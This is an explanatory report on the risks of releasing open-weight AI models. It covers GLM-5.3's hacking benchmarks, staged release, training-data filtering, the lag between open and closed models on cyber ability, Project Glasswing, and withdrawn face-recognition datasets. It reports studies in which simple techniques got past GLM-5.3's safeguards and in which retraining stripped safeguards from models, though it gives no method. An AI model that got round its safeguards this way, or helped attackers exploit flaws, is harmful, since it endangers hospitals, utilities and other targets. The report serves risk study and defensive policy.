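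The estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. One example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, which the Chinese developer Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 with results from two tests of hacking ability. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, and ExploitBench tests how far it can get in turning flaws into working attacks. The scores below are Z.ai's, from its model card, *GLM-5.3*, and from a Reuters story by Baptista and Chen.

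| Model | Who can use it | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Anyone | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Anyone | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Anyone, after a two-week delay | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Organisations that Anthropic has vetted | 83.8% | 78.0% |

A new model should be compared with the best tool that a likely misuser can obtain and use without safeguards. GLM-5.3 was no better than Mythos 5 at building attacks, but few criminals can get access to Mythos 5, so for most of them the relevant baseline was Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 was only slightly better than Kimi K3 at finding flaws, but much better at exploiting them.

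The ExploitBench scores also show how increases accumulate. The best open-weight score rose by about a third from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3, then by about two thirds from Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3. A rule allowing any release that scored less than twice the previous best would have allowed both, even though together they more than doubled the score in about two months.

A higher score does not mean proportionally more harm. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint test of Kimi K3 by US and UK government institutes in July. Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3's score of 32% therefore came entirely from earlier steps in an attack, which may be little use to someone who can't complete the rest.

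GLM-5.3 got further in tests by an outside security company, Irregular, completing three of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once. That was Irregular's strongest result from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This is still limited success, and real networks may have defenders who notice an attack in progress.

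### What can change only before release

Before release, a developer decides how large a model will be, what text it learns from, which skills to reward in training, and who gets access first. Once the weights are public, the developer can make these decisions only for the next model.

What a developer should test also depends on how it releases the model. A hosted model can be tested as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring switched on. An open-weight developer needs to test what a capable attacker could turn the weights into. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that such a developer attack its own model before release, for example by retraining it for a harmful purpose. They cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between an intact model and one stripped of its safeguards grows with model size. A developer planning a larger model should therefore expect tests with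 the safeguards in place to underestimate its dangerous ability by more.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that further training can often remove safeguards added to an already trained model. This makes it attractive to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from trillions of words of mostly internet text. Developers can filter that text beforehand. The best-known test of whether this protects an open-weight model is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed.

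The filter first used a program to pick out documents containing suspicious terms, then a classifier to select which of them to remove. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. It also removed many harmless documents.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as an attacker might, by retraining them for up to 10,000 steps on as many as 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models were still substantially resistant, and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added later. The filtering did not measurably reduce ability in unrelated subjects.

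The protection failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. A filtered model hasn't memorised the dangerous facts, but it can still use them if they are provided, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who have the model but don't know what to look for, and less against people who already have the right scientific papers. This is one reason to control access to new biological data as well.

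These were small models, and the test questions were only a proxy for the ability to cause harm. GLM-5.3 is more than 100 times larger. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need more thorough filtering. If a filter misses one document in a hundred, a large model may learn enough from what remains to be dangerous, even if a small model would learn little.

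Other results are mixed. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted harmful retraining far better than models patched after training. But when other researchers tested a form of filtering on OpenAI's gpt-oss, it was ineffective. Casper and colleagues suggest that success depends on the details of the filter, and note that developers often don't publish how much data they removed. They also find that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow topics. It is less durable against simple tendencies such as rudeness, probably because a model can relearn those from a few examples.

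Filtering the training text may also be the wrong way to limit a model's hacking ability. Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and removing it could make the model worse at ordinary programming. Models can also gain hacking skills later in training. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains came from later training, in which it practised tasks and received rewards for succeeding. Z.ai deliberately rewarded it for finding flaws, but acknowledged in the model card that its cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Filtering the original text might not have prevented this. Z.ai would probably have had to leave some tasks out of the later training, or stop and test the model more often as its skills grew.

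### The two-week delay for GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a small group first and larger groups later, so it can still change its plans before the weights are public. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly cite safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

On 14 August Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking…* (2026). It gave developers access through its own servers on 19 August, as 钛媒体's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* reports, and published the weights on 28 August.

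Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. It had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so Z.ai could enforce the other safeguards only on its own servers.

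GLM-5.3's licence adds little protection. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service to others, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Very few companies are that large, and they are among the least likely to help criminals.

Z.ai does not appear to have said publicly what result would have stopped publication. It announced the approximate date before it had finished the assessments, and the model card reports many capability scores but no safety test results. The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai rules out releasing red-zone models, but it appeared only in November. The framework presents GLM-5.3's release as a good example of staged access, but without a stopping rule, a staged release can easily go ahead on schedule whatever the assessments find.

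A month after GLM-5.3 was published, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, though they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Outside testers could have run similar tests during the two weeks, and a poor result might have persuaded Z.ai to wait. Stronger refusals would mainly have hindered unskilled users.

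The delay may still have helped defenders. Z.ai and more than ten security teams, including groups from Tsinghua University and Tencent, had used GLM models since GLM-5.2 to look for flaws in real software. They found 2,436 in 269 projects and began reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases, according to *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026). If a software maker repairs a flaw before the weights are released, users of the new model can't exploit it on updated systems. But two weeks is a short time to repair thousands of flaws, and many of the systems would also need to install the updates.

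A more useful staged release would set its conditions in advance. For example, a developer could commit to postponing publication if outside testers removed the model's safeguards and got it to complete more than a certain number of simulated attacks. It could also name who would decide and publish the result. The developer could also stop at an earlier stage, by keeping the model hosted or letting only approved users download it. Controlled downloads are risky, though, because one careless or dishonest user can make the release irreversible, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

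### If another developer will publish anyway

Holding back a dangerous model can prevent harm until a rival publishes a similar one, even if the rival is certain to do so eventually. A serious objection to voluntary restraint is that it may achieve nothing except losing customers to a developer that publishes. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

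Suppose a new model would lead to 1,000 extra break-ins a month, and a rival will publish an equally capable one in six months. Holding back the first model prevents up to 6,000 break-ins. That falls to 1,000 if the rival needs only one month, and to zero if an equally capable model is already out. In the earlier formula, displacement is low until the rival publishes and close to 1 afterwards. Some targets will also have better defences by the time the rival publishes, so part of the benefit can outlast the delay.

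The example assumes that the rival's date is fixed, but one developer's decision can change another's. Publishing a model can speed up its successors because other developers can build on the weights. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score without training a new base model. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-funded team could have attempted something similar. That team would have needed a great deal of computing power and many practice tasks, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as too numerous for Z.ai's developers to build by hand. The marginal risk of GLM-5.2 therefore included some of the risk that later appeared in GLM-5.3, and holding back GLM-5.3 would not have completely prevented others from building a similar model from GLM-5.2.

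Developers can also copy each other's restraint. Z.ai's plan to start with selected partners resembled Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, and Wagner called it a kind of "'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics", after Anthropic's programme for defenders. But this is weak evidence, because it is only one case and Z.ai published the weights two weeks later. A developer might equally see a rival's delay as a chance to win customers. If every developer expects the others to publish, all of them may do so even if each would prefer that nobody did, and only a rule that applies to all of them would change that.

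### Below, level with or ahead of the open frontier

The value of holding back a model depends on how it compares with the open frontier, meaning the best open-weight models already available. Restricting a model that is clearly below the open frontier protects almost nobody, because misusers can download a better one. The exception is a weaker model that is much easier to run, because one that fits on a laptop can give harmful abilities to people who can't run Kimi K3.

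Restricting a model that only matches the best open models usually achieves little, but it can matter more if the new model is cheaper to run. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both score 60 points on a widely used index of general ability. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights fit in the memory of six Nvidia H200 chips, while Kimi K3's need about 20. Many more organisations can afford six, so GLM-5.3 probably increased the number of people who could use such a model, even where it added no new capabilities. A second equal model also makes the first harder to contain. If hosting sites and inference providers withdrew Kimi K3, its users could switch to GLM-5.3.

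Restriction helps most when a model is more capable than any openly available one, as GLM-5.3 was at building attacks. Nobody could download an equal substitute at the time, so a longer delay could have prevented harm until another developer caught up. The delay would also have kept the model from defenders without access to Mythos 5, though Z.ai could have continued to serve many of them from its own computers.

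Tse and colleagues instead compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. They recommend outside audits and the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, standard tests for those at the same level, and lighter measures for those well below. This could understate the risk of a model like GLM-5.3, which scores about as well on hacking as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best closed models are a reasonable guide to what defenders may already have seen, but people whom Anthropic or OpenAI would refuse to serve gain an ability only when it becomes available elsewhere.

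A developer also needs to compare models separately on each dangerous ability. GLM-5.3 was level with Kimi K3 overall, but slightly ahead at finding flaws and far ahead at exploiting them. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that restricting GLM-5.3 hardly mattered.

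## How long do defenders have before a capability spreads?

In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. This lag is the preparation window, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to download and some defenders can already use it themselves. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's attempt to use such a window, found software flaws much faster than people could fix them.

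### Why limits on a fixed capability weaken

Training the world's best model costs more every year, but matching what an older model could do gets cheaper. Toner bases her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on this difference. She notes that a task may at first need a world-class computing cluster but run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

Limits on the newest systems can last, because building one may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. But limits on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid, have to cover more computers and more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

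Preventing misuse usually means limiting access to a fixed level of capability. A water company with a ten-year-old control system is in danger once attackers can break into that system, whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. Toner therefore treats delay as useful but temporary, and wants governments and companies to use the time to strengthen defences. They could teach infrastructure operators about likely attacks, build the newest models' skills into common security products, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Toner is not a security specialist and offers these only as illustrations.

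She also explains that the plan could fail if operators cannot change their systems in time or if several threats arrive at once. A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the window without warning. This is a realistic worry because GLM-5.3 improved through later training alone.

### The lag in hacking

The most detailed measurement comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones.

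The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking cryptography. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience, while eight needed the skills of someone with at least ten years in the field. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

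The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. The fall to between four and seven does not mean that open-weight models are closer in ability, because closed models are also improving faster. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If these trends are right, the best closed models can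 complete tasks that are longer by this factor:

2^(lag / doubling time)

The factor was 1.7 to 2.4 with the older figures and is 1.8 to 2.8 with the newer ones. This rough comparison suggests that defenders lost time while open-weight models gained little ground, if any.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' own prices, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repetition helps little if the model always gets stuck at the same step. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12.

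AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results may overstate what a model could do to a well-run company. But AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so it probably slightly underestimated them. It regards the network result as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks, because a model can stall when it loses track of a long plan as well as when it lacks hacking skill. The results also do not measure how long the window is in other fields, such as biology.

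### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated network in July. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while two closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

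How long defenders have depends on how reliable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. Someone attacking thousands of poorly defended firms may be satisfied with one success in ten, but a company that monitors its network could detect the attacker from the nine failures.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on Irregular's simulated multi-stage attacks. Closed models began to complete some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to do so. Kimi K3 also made progress on finding new flaws in real software but produced no verified result.

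By Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, GLM-5.3 matches closed models from early 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April. But GLM-5.3 had already caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them, so defenders can have months less to prepare for one skill than for another.

Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight models are already so useful to attackers that the debate over restricting Mythos no longer matters. The tests support its claim that open-weight models are already very useful to attackers, but the best closed models were still far better at completing attacks, and a lead of a few months is valuable if defenders use it.

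### Why estimates of the lag disagree

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. On that index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed models since January 2026. Epoch AI's previous estimate was three months. A separate comparison across 17 tests measured how long open-weight models took to match each score set by a closed model. The lag was much longer on tests with private questions.

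4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* reports an estimate for hacking alone, based on GLM-5.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| 4o4 AI, GLM-5 | Hacking | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, models to about October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | 4 |
| 17 tests, those with public questions | Mixed | 4–6 |
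| 17 tests, those with private questions | Mixed | 8–10 |

Questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also train models on similar questions. If makers of open-weight models do this more than other developers, public tests make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Private tests can make these models look further behind than they are. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside providers, and a faulty setup there would lower the scores.

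All these estimates compare today's open-weight models with older closed ones, but defenders need to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model. The average also leaves out any score that no open-weight model has reached yet, even after a year, so it may understate the window for the hardest skills. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

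A hospital planning its defences should probably assume it has four to seven months before hacking capabilities spread. If the window is longer, the hospital has lost little by preparing early. It should also assume that the model that spreads them will lack working safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit.

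### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, when it announced its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software received access to the model, so they could search their own programs and open-source ones for flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations.

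The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic calculated this total from a survey of some of its partners and thinks the true impact is at least five times greater. The total counts discoveries, so it does not show how much safer the partners' software became.

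Outsiders can check Anthropic's work only when it involves open-source software. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix their own products, and those fixes never appear in Anthropic's public ledger.

### How many flaws did people fix?

About 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported had a confirmed fix by the end of November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 fixes for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. In May the share was about 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Some of the flaws had been reported so recently that developers had barely had time to fix them.

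The security company VulnCheck judges Glasswing's results harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a rate of less than 1%. But most of those findings were unchecked. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total includes every crash or possible flaw that Claude produced, before anyone reviewed it.

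The number of fixes is also uncertain. VulnCheck took its figure of 217 from Anthropic's ledger, which lists individual flaws. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the ledger showed 202 fixes while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. VulnCheck's claim that only 15 more fixes arrived by November relies on the ledger, but the dashboard count seems to have grown by about 200 in that time.

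Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each report, which lets outsiders confirm later that the report is unchanged, but the fingerprints don't help them judge the totals now.

Human review is a large part of the delay. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible vulnerabilities Claude had found and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). They had reviewed 5,008 by 26 August, a rate of about 20 a day between the two dates. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, even if Claude found nothing new.

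Anthropic has tried to shorten the queue by sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who agree to take them, and by offering a tool that lets maintainers run scans themselves. This leaves the checking to maintainers, who are often volunteers, and some had already asked Anthropic to slow down. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, received 45 reports and analysed 34. Of those 34, 19 were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six that were, all of low severity. Curl is only one project, and the firms' 94% confirmation rate shows that reports are much more reliable after review.

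Defenders cannot rely on Claude's severity ratings alone to decide which flaws to fix first. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

Companies repaired their own code faster. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its Claude Security product had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they did not have to wait for volunteers.

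None of this shows how many attacks Glasswing prevented. Only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic are known to have been exploited, but attackers may have had little interest in the others. A better test would be to run a newly published open-weight model on versions of the same programs from before and after Glasswing. If it found far fewer exploitable flaws in the later versions, the partners would have made good use of the time before the capability spread.

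### Hospitals, utilities and small firms

A hospital buys most of its software, so it has to wait for a supplier to write a fix, then test the update and install it without interrupting care. Anthropic says serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

If a fix takes two weeks to develop and organisations need another three months to install it, the two stages take about three and a half months. A window of four to seven months then leaves between two weeks and three and a half months to find, check and report the flaw. Even this may be optimistic, because the two-week average probably leaves out flaws that nobody had fixed yet, and organisations have less reason to hurry before criminals start exploiting a flaw. A small firm with no security staff may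 take much longer.

Old equipment is a harder problem. A hospital that replaces its connected machines every ten years, for example, would replace only about one in 20 in a six-month window. For the rest, it could take steps that don't depend on a particular fix arriving in time, such as disconnecting machines that don't need the internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping good records of network activity.

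Such organisations also joined Glasswing late. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that power, water and healthcare were not well represented among the first partners. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some from those industries. The new organisations still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Eight weeks is between a quarter and a half of a window of four to seven months.

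Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but by then it had accepted only about 200 organisations into Glasswing. In October the company expanded a separate programme for verified security teams, with three levels of access. That helps organisations with a security team, but a dental practice or village water company probably doesn't have one.

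### What lengthens the window

Developers and governments can give defenders more time by delaying the release of open-weight models. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 added little to a lag of several months. Limits on chips or distillation may delay the next model by more. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results. If US models refuse most hacking requests, a model trained on their answers will learn little about hacking. The evidence is circumstantial, and Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, may just have concentrated on other skills.

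Earlier warnings can also give defenders more time. Toner wants developers to test for dangerous abilities and warn people as soon as one is clearly on the way. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A utility can use a forecast like that to decide whether to bring forward next year's repairs. Giving more defenders early access would help too, but each new partner adds to the risk of unauthorised access, as happened with Mythos Preview.

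Defenders can do more in a short window if flaws are repaired faster. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company discloses a serious flaw from 90 days to 30. A shorter deadline puts pressure on software makers, but it could hurt a hospital that needs three months to install the fix. Paying more people to review and repair open-source flaws would avoid this problem. It would probably also help more than spending the money on finding more flaws, since a queue of reports is already waiting to be checked.

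### People who never receive the defences

Defenders can use the time before a capability spreads to protect even people who have never heard of it. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone whose browser updates itself gets the fix. But not every fix reaches users this way. Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a security component in billions of devices, and wolfSSL's developers have repaired it. Someone with an old router that uses wolfSSL remains exposed if the manufacturer never sends out an update.

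Suppose attackers with a new open-weight model could break into 1,000 small firms, 600 of which have software that updates automatically. A fix released during the window protects those 600. Doubling the window helps the other 400 only if someone uses the extra time to help them. They could even end up worse off if attackers who can no longer break into the 600 target them instead.

Small firms rarely have the staff to protect themselves within a few months, so their suppliers can probably do the most useful work. An accounting-software company might protect thousands of customers at once by switching on automatic updates. Governments could start with suppliers whose customers are least able to install fixes, and pay to replace or disconnect systems that no longer receive fixes.

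## What can be protected after faces have been scraped?

The law can still keep new people out of face-search databases, and limits on who may search a database also help the people already in it. Withdrawing a collection of photographs does much less, because by then others have usually copied the pictures or trained models on them.

### How a face search works

Face-recognition software finds the face in a photograph and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place. A neural network then turns the picture into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. ArcFace, an open-source system that Dulhanty and Wong examined in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), uses 512 numbers. The network learns from millions of labelled photographs to give similar numbers to two pictures of the same person and different numbers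 to pictures of different people.

When someone unlocks a phone, the software compares one new template with the owner's stored template. To identify a stranger, a search engine has to compare the new template with every template in its database. If g(x) is the template of the new picture x, the usual rule is to choose the stored picture x′ with the smallest value of:

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The distance between two templates is like the distance between two points on a map, but with 512 coordinates instead of two. A search engine can set a maximum distance beyond which it reports no match. A higher limit finds more genuine matches, but also more strangers who look alike.

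Replacing stolen face templates does not help someone whose photographs have been scraped. A bank can scramble the numbers in its templates with a secret key and change the key after a theft, much as a person changes a leaked password. But a scraper that has the photographs can compute new templates from them at any time.

### Collections, databases and models

People often call all of the following "face datasets" or "face recognition", but deleting each of them protects different people.

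| | What it contains | What deleting one copy achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Training collection | Photographs, usually sorted by person | The holder can't train new models on it |
| Search database | Photographs, templates and links to the original web pages | The holder can't use it to identify the people in it |
| Trained model | Weights that turn any face into a template | The holder has to find or train another model |

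A face-recognition model can recognise people whose pictures it never saw in training. Dulhanty and Wong tested a version of ArcFace on 1,000 people from its training data and 1,000 others, using 50 pictures of each. The model had to find each person among more than a million pictures of other people. Its first answer was correct 79.71% of the time for people in the training data and 75.73% of the time for the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how famous they were, but the gap is small.

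Removing one woman's pictures from a training collection would therefore do little to stop a search engine recognising her, but deleting them from the search database would do much more, as long as no other company had them.

### What happened to the withdrawn collections

In 2016, Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a training dataset of about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people. DukeMTMC consisted of video recorded on Duke University's campus. Their creators withdrew both datasets in the first half of 2019, after investigators criticised how the pictures had been gathered and how others were using them.

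For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan read 946 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, the older Labeled Faces in the Wild, or derivatives of the three. They found that MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two public archives, and that 20 GitHub repositories still offered models trained on it. They found no surviving copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still contained its images.

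In the researchers' sample of about a fifth of the papers, those published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. That suggests roughly 270 and 365 uses across all the papers from that year. DukeMTMC was used more even though its original had disappeared. One reason is that many teams used DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of images cropped from the original videos, and didn't need the videos themselves. These counts are minimums, since the researchers could not find every derivative and mostly did not look at use outside published research.

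The withdrawals might have worked better if the creators had explained them. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised, though not through official channels, for breaking the university's research rules. Someone who found a copy elsewhere could easily have missed both statements. MS-Celeb-1M's licence did not help much either. It allowed only non-commercial research, but just three of the 21 repositories with models trained on the dataset passed on that restriction.

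This research is now five years old, but people still use the derivatives. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) combined four large collections into a new test set of 99,928 images of 2,069 people. The four included MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and MegaFace, whose training set contained 4.7 million Flickr photographs of 672,057 people. MegaFace's creators had withdrawn it when the associated competition ended, according to *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023).

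The new test set has a good purpose, comparing programs that disguise faces in photographs. But it is also another derivative of the dataset Microsoft withdrew seven years earlier, and its creators are releasing it for others to use.

MS-Celeb-1M has at least stopped growing. A child born in 2020 is not in it, so it can only put her at risk indirectly, if a search engine collects her photographs and uses a model trained on the old pictures. A database that is still adding photographs is a greater danger to her.

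### LAION-5B and its cleaned replacement

The German nonprofit LAION withdrew and then replaced a much larger collection, LAION-5B, which it had published in 2022 for training image models. LAION-5B contained about 5.85 billion links to pictures, with their online captions. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, had already found pornography and images of rape in its predecessor, which LAION had gathered automatically from web pages.

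In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images, and the nonprofit LAION withdrew the dataset. Eight months later, LAION published Re-LAION-5B, which left out 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, and urged people to stop using the old version.

Researchers have a reason to give up their old copies of a dataset when its publisher offers a replacement, but Microsoft never offered one for MS-Celeb-1M. Distributing links instead of pictures, as LAION does, also helps. If a parent deletes a photograph from a website, people who download the collection later can't get it through the link, although earlier users may have kept a copy.

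The cleaning removed only about one link in 2.5 million. It targeted illegal images, but the collection also contained ordinary family photographs. Human Rights Watch had found identifiable pictures of Brazilian and Australian children in the original, some with their names. The replacement also does not change models that developers have already trained on the old version, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

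### Clearview AI and its fines

Clearview AI's search database should be easier to delete than MS-Celeb-1M because the company keeps it on its own systems. A court with power over Clearview could order it to erase the pictures, but regulators have struggled to establish that power. Even if Clearview erased them, another company could scrape the same websites.

Clearview had about 3 billion images in January 2020 and more than 20 billion by May 2022. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, puts the figure at 60 billion faces. Many of these must show the same people, since the world's population is only about 8 billion.

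Clearview's search results include information from the pages where it found each face. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the company was testing a tool that can then look for a person's possible addresses, employers and associates. Such a tool would increase g(t), the term in the earlier formula for further harm to people already exposed, even if Clearview never collected another photograph of them.

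Data protection regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They also ordered it to stop collecting pictures of their countries' residents or to delete those it had. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes the regulators' authority. According to Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023), it refused to pay the French fine. France added a penalty of €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order.

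European regulators can punish Clearview's European customers more easily than Clearview itself, because those customers are within their jurisdiction. Newsio reports that Sweden fined its police authority more than $300,000 in 2021 for using Clearview illegally. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A criminal case could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe, even if the company has no assets there to seize.

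### The UK case

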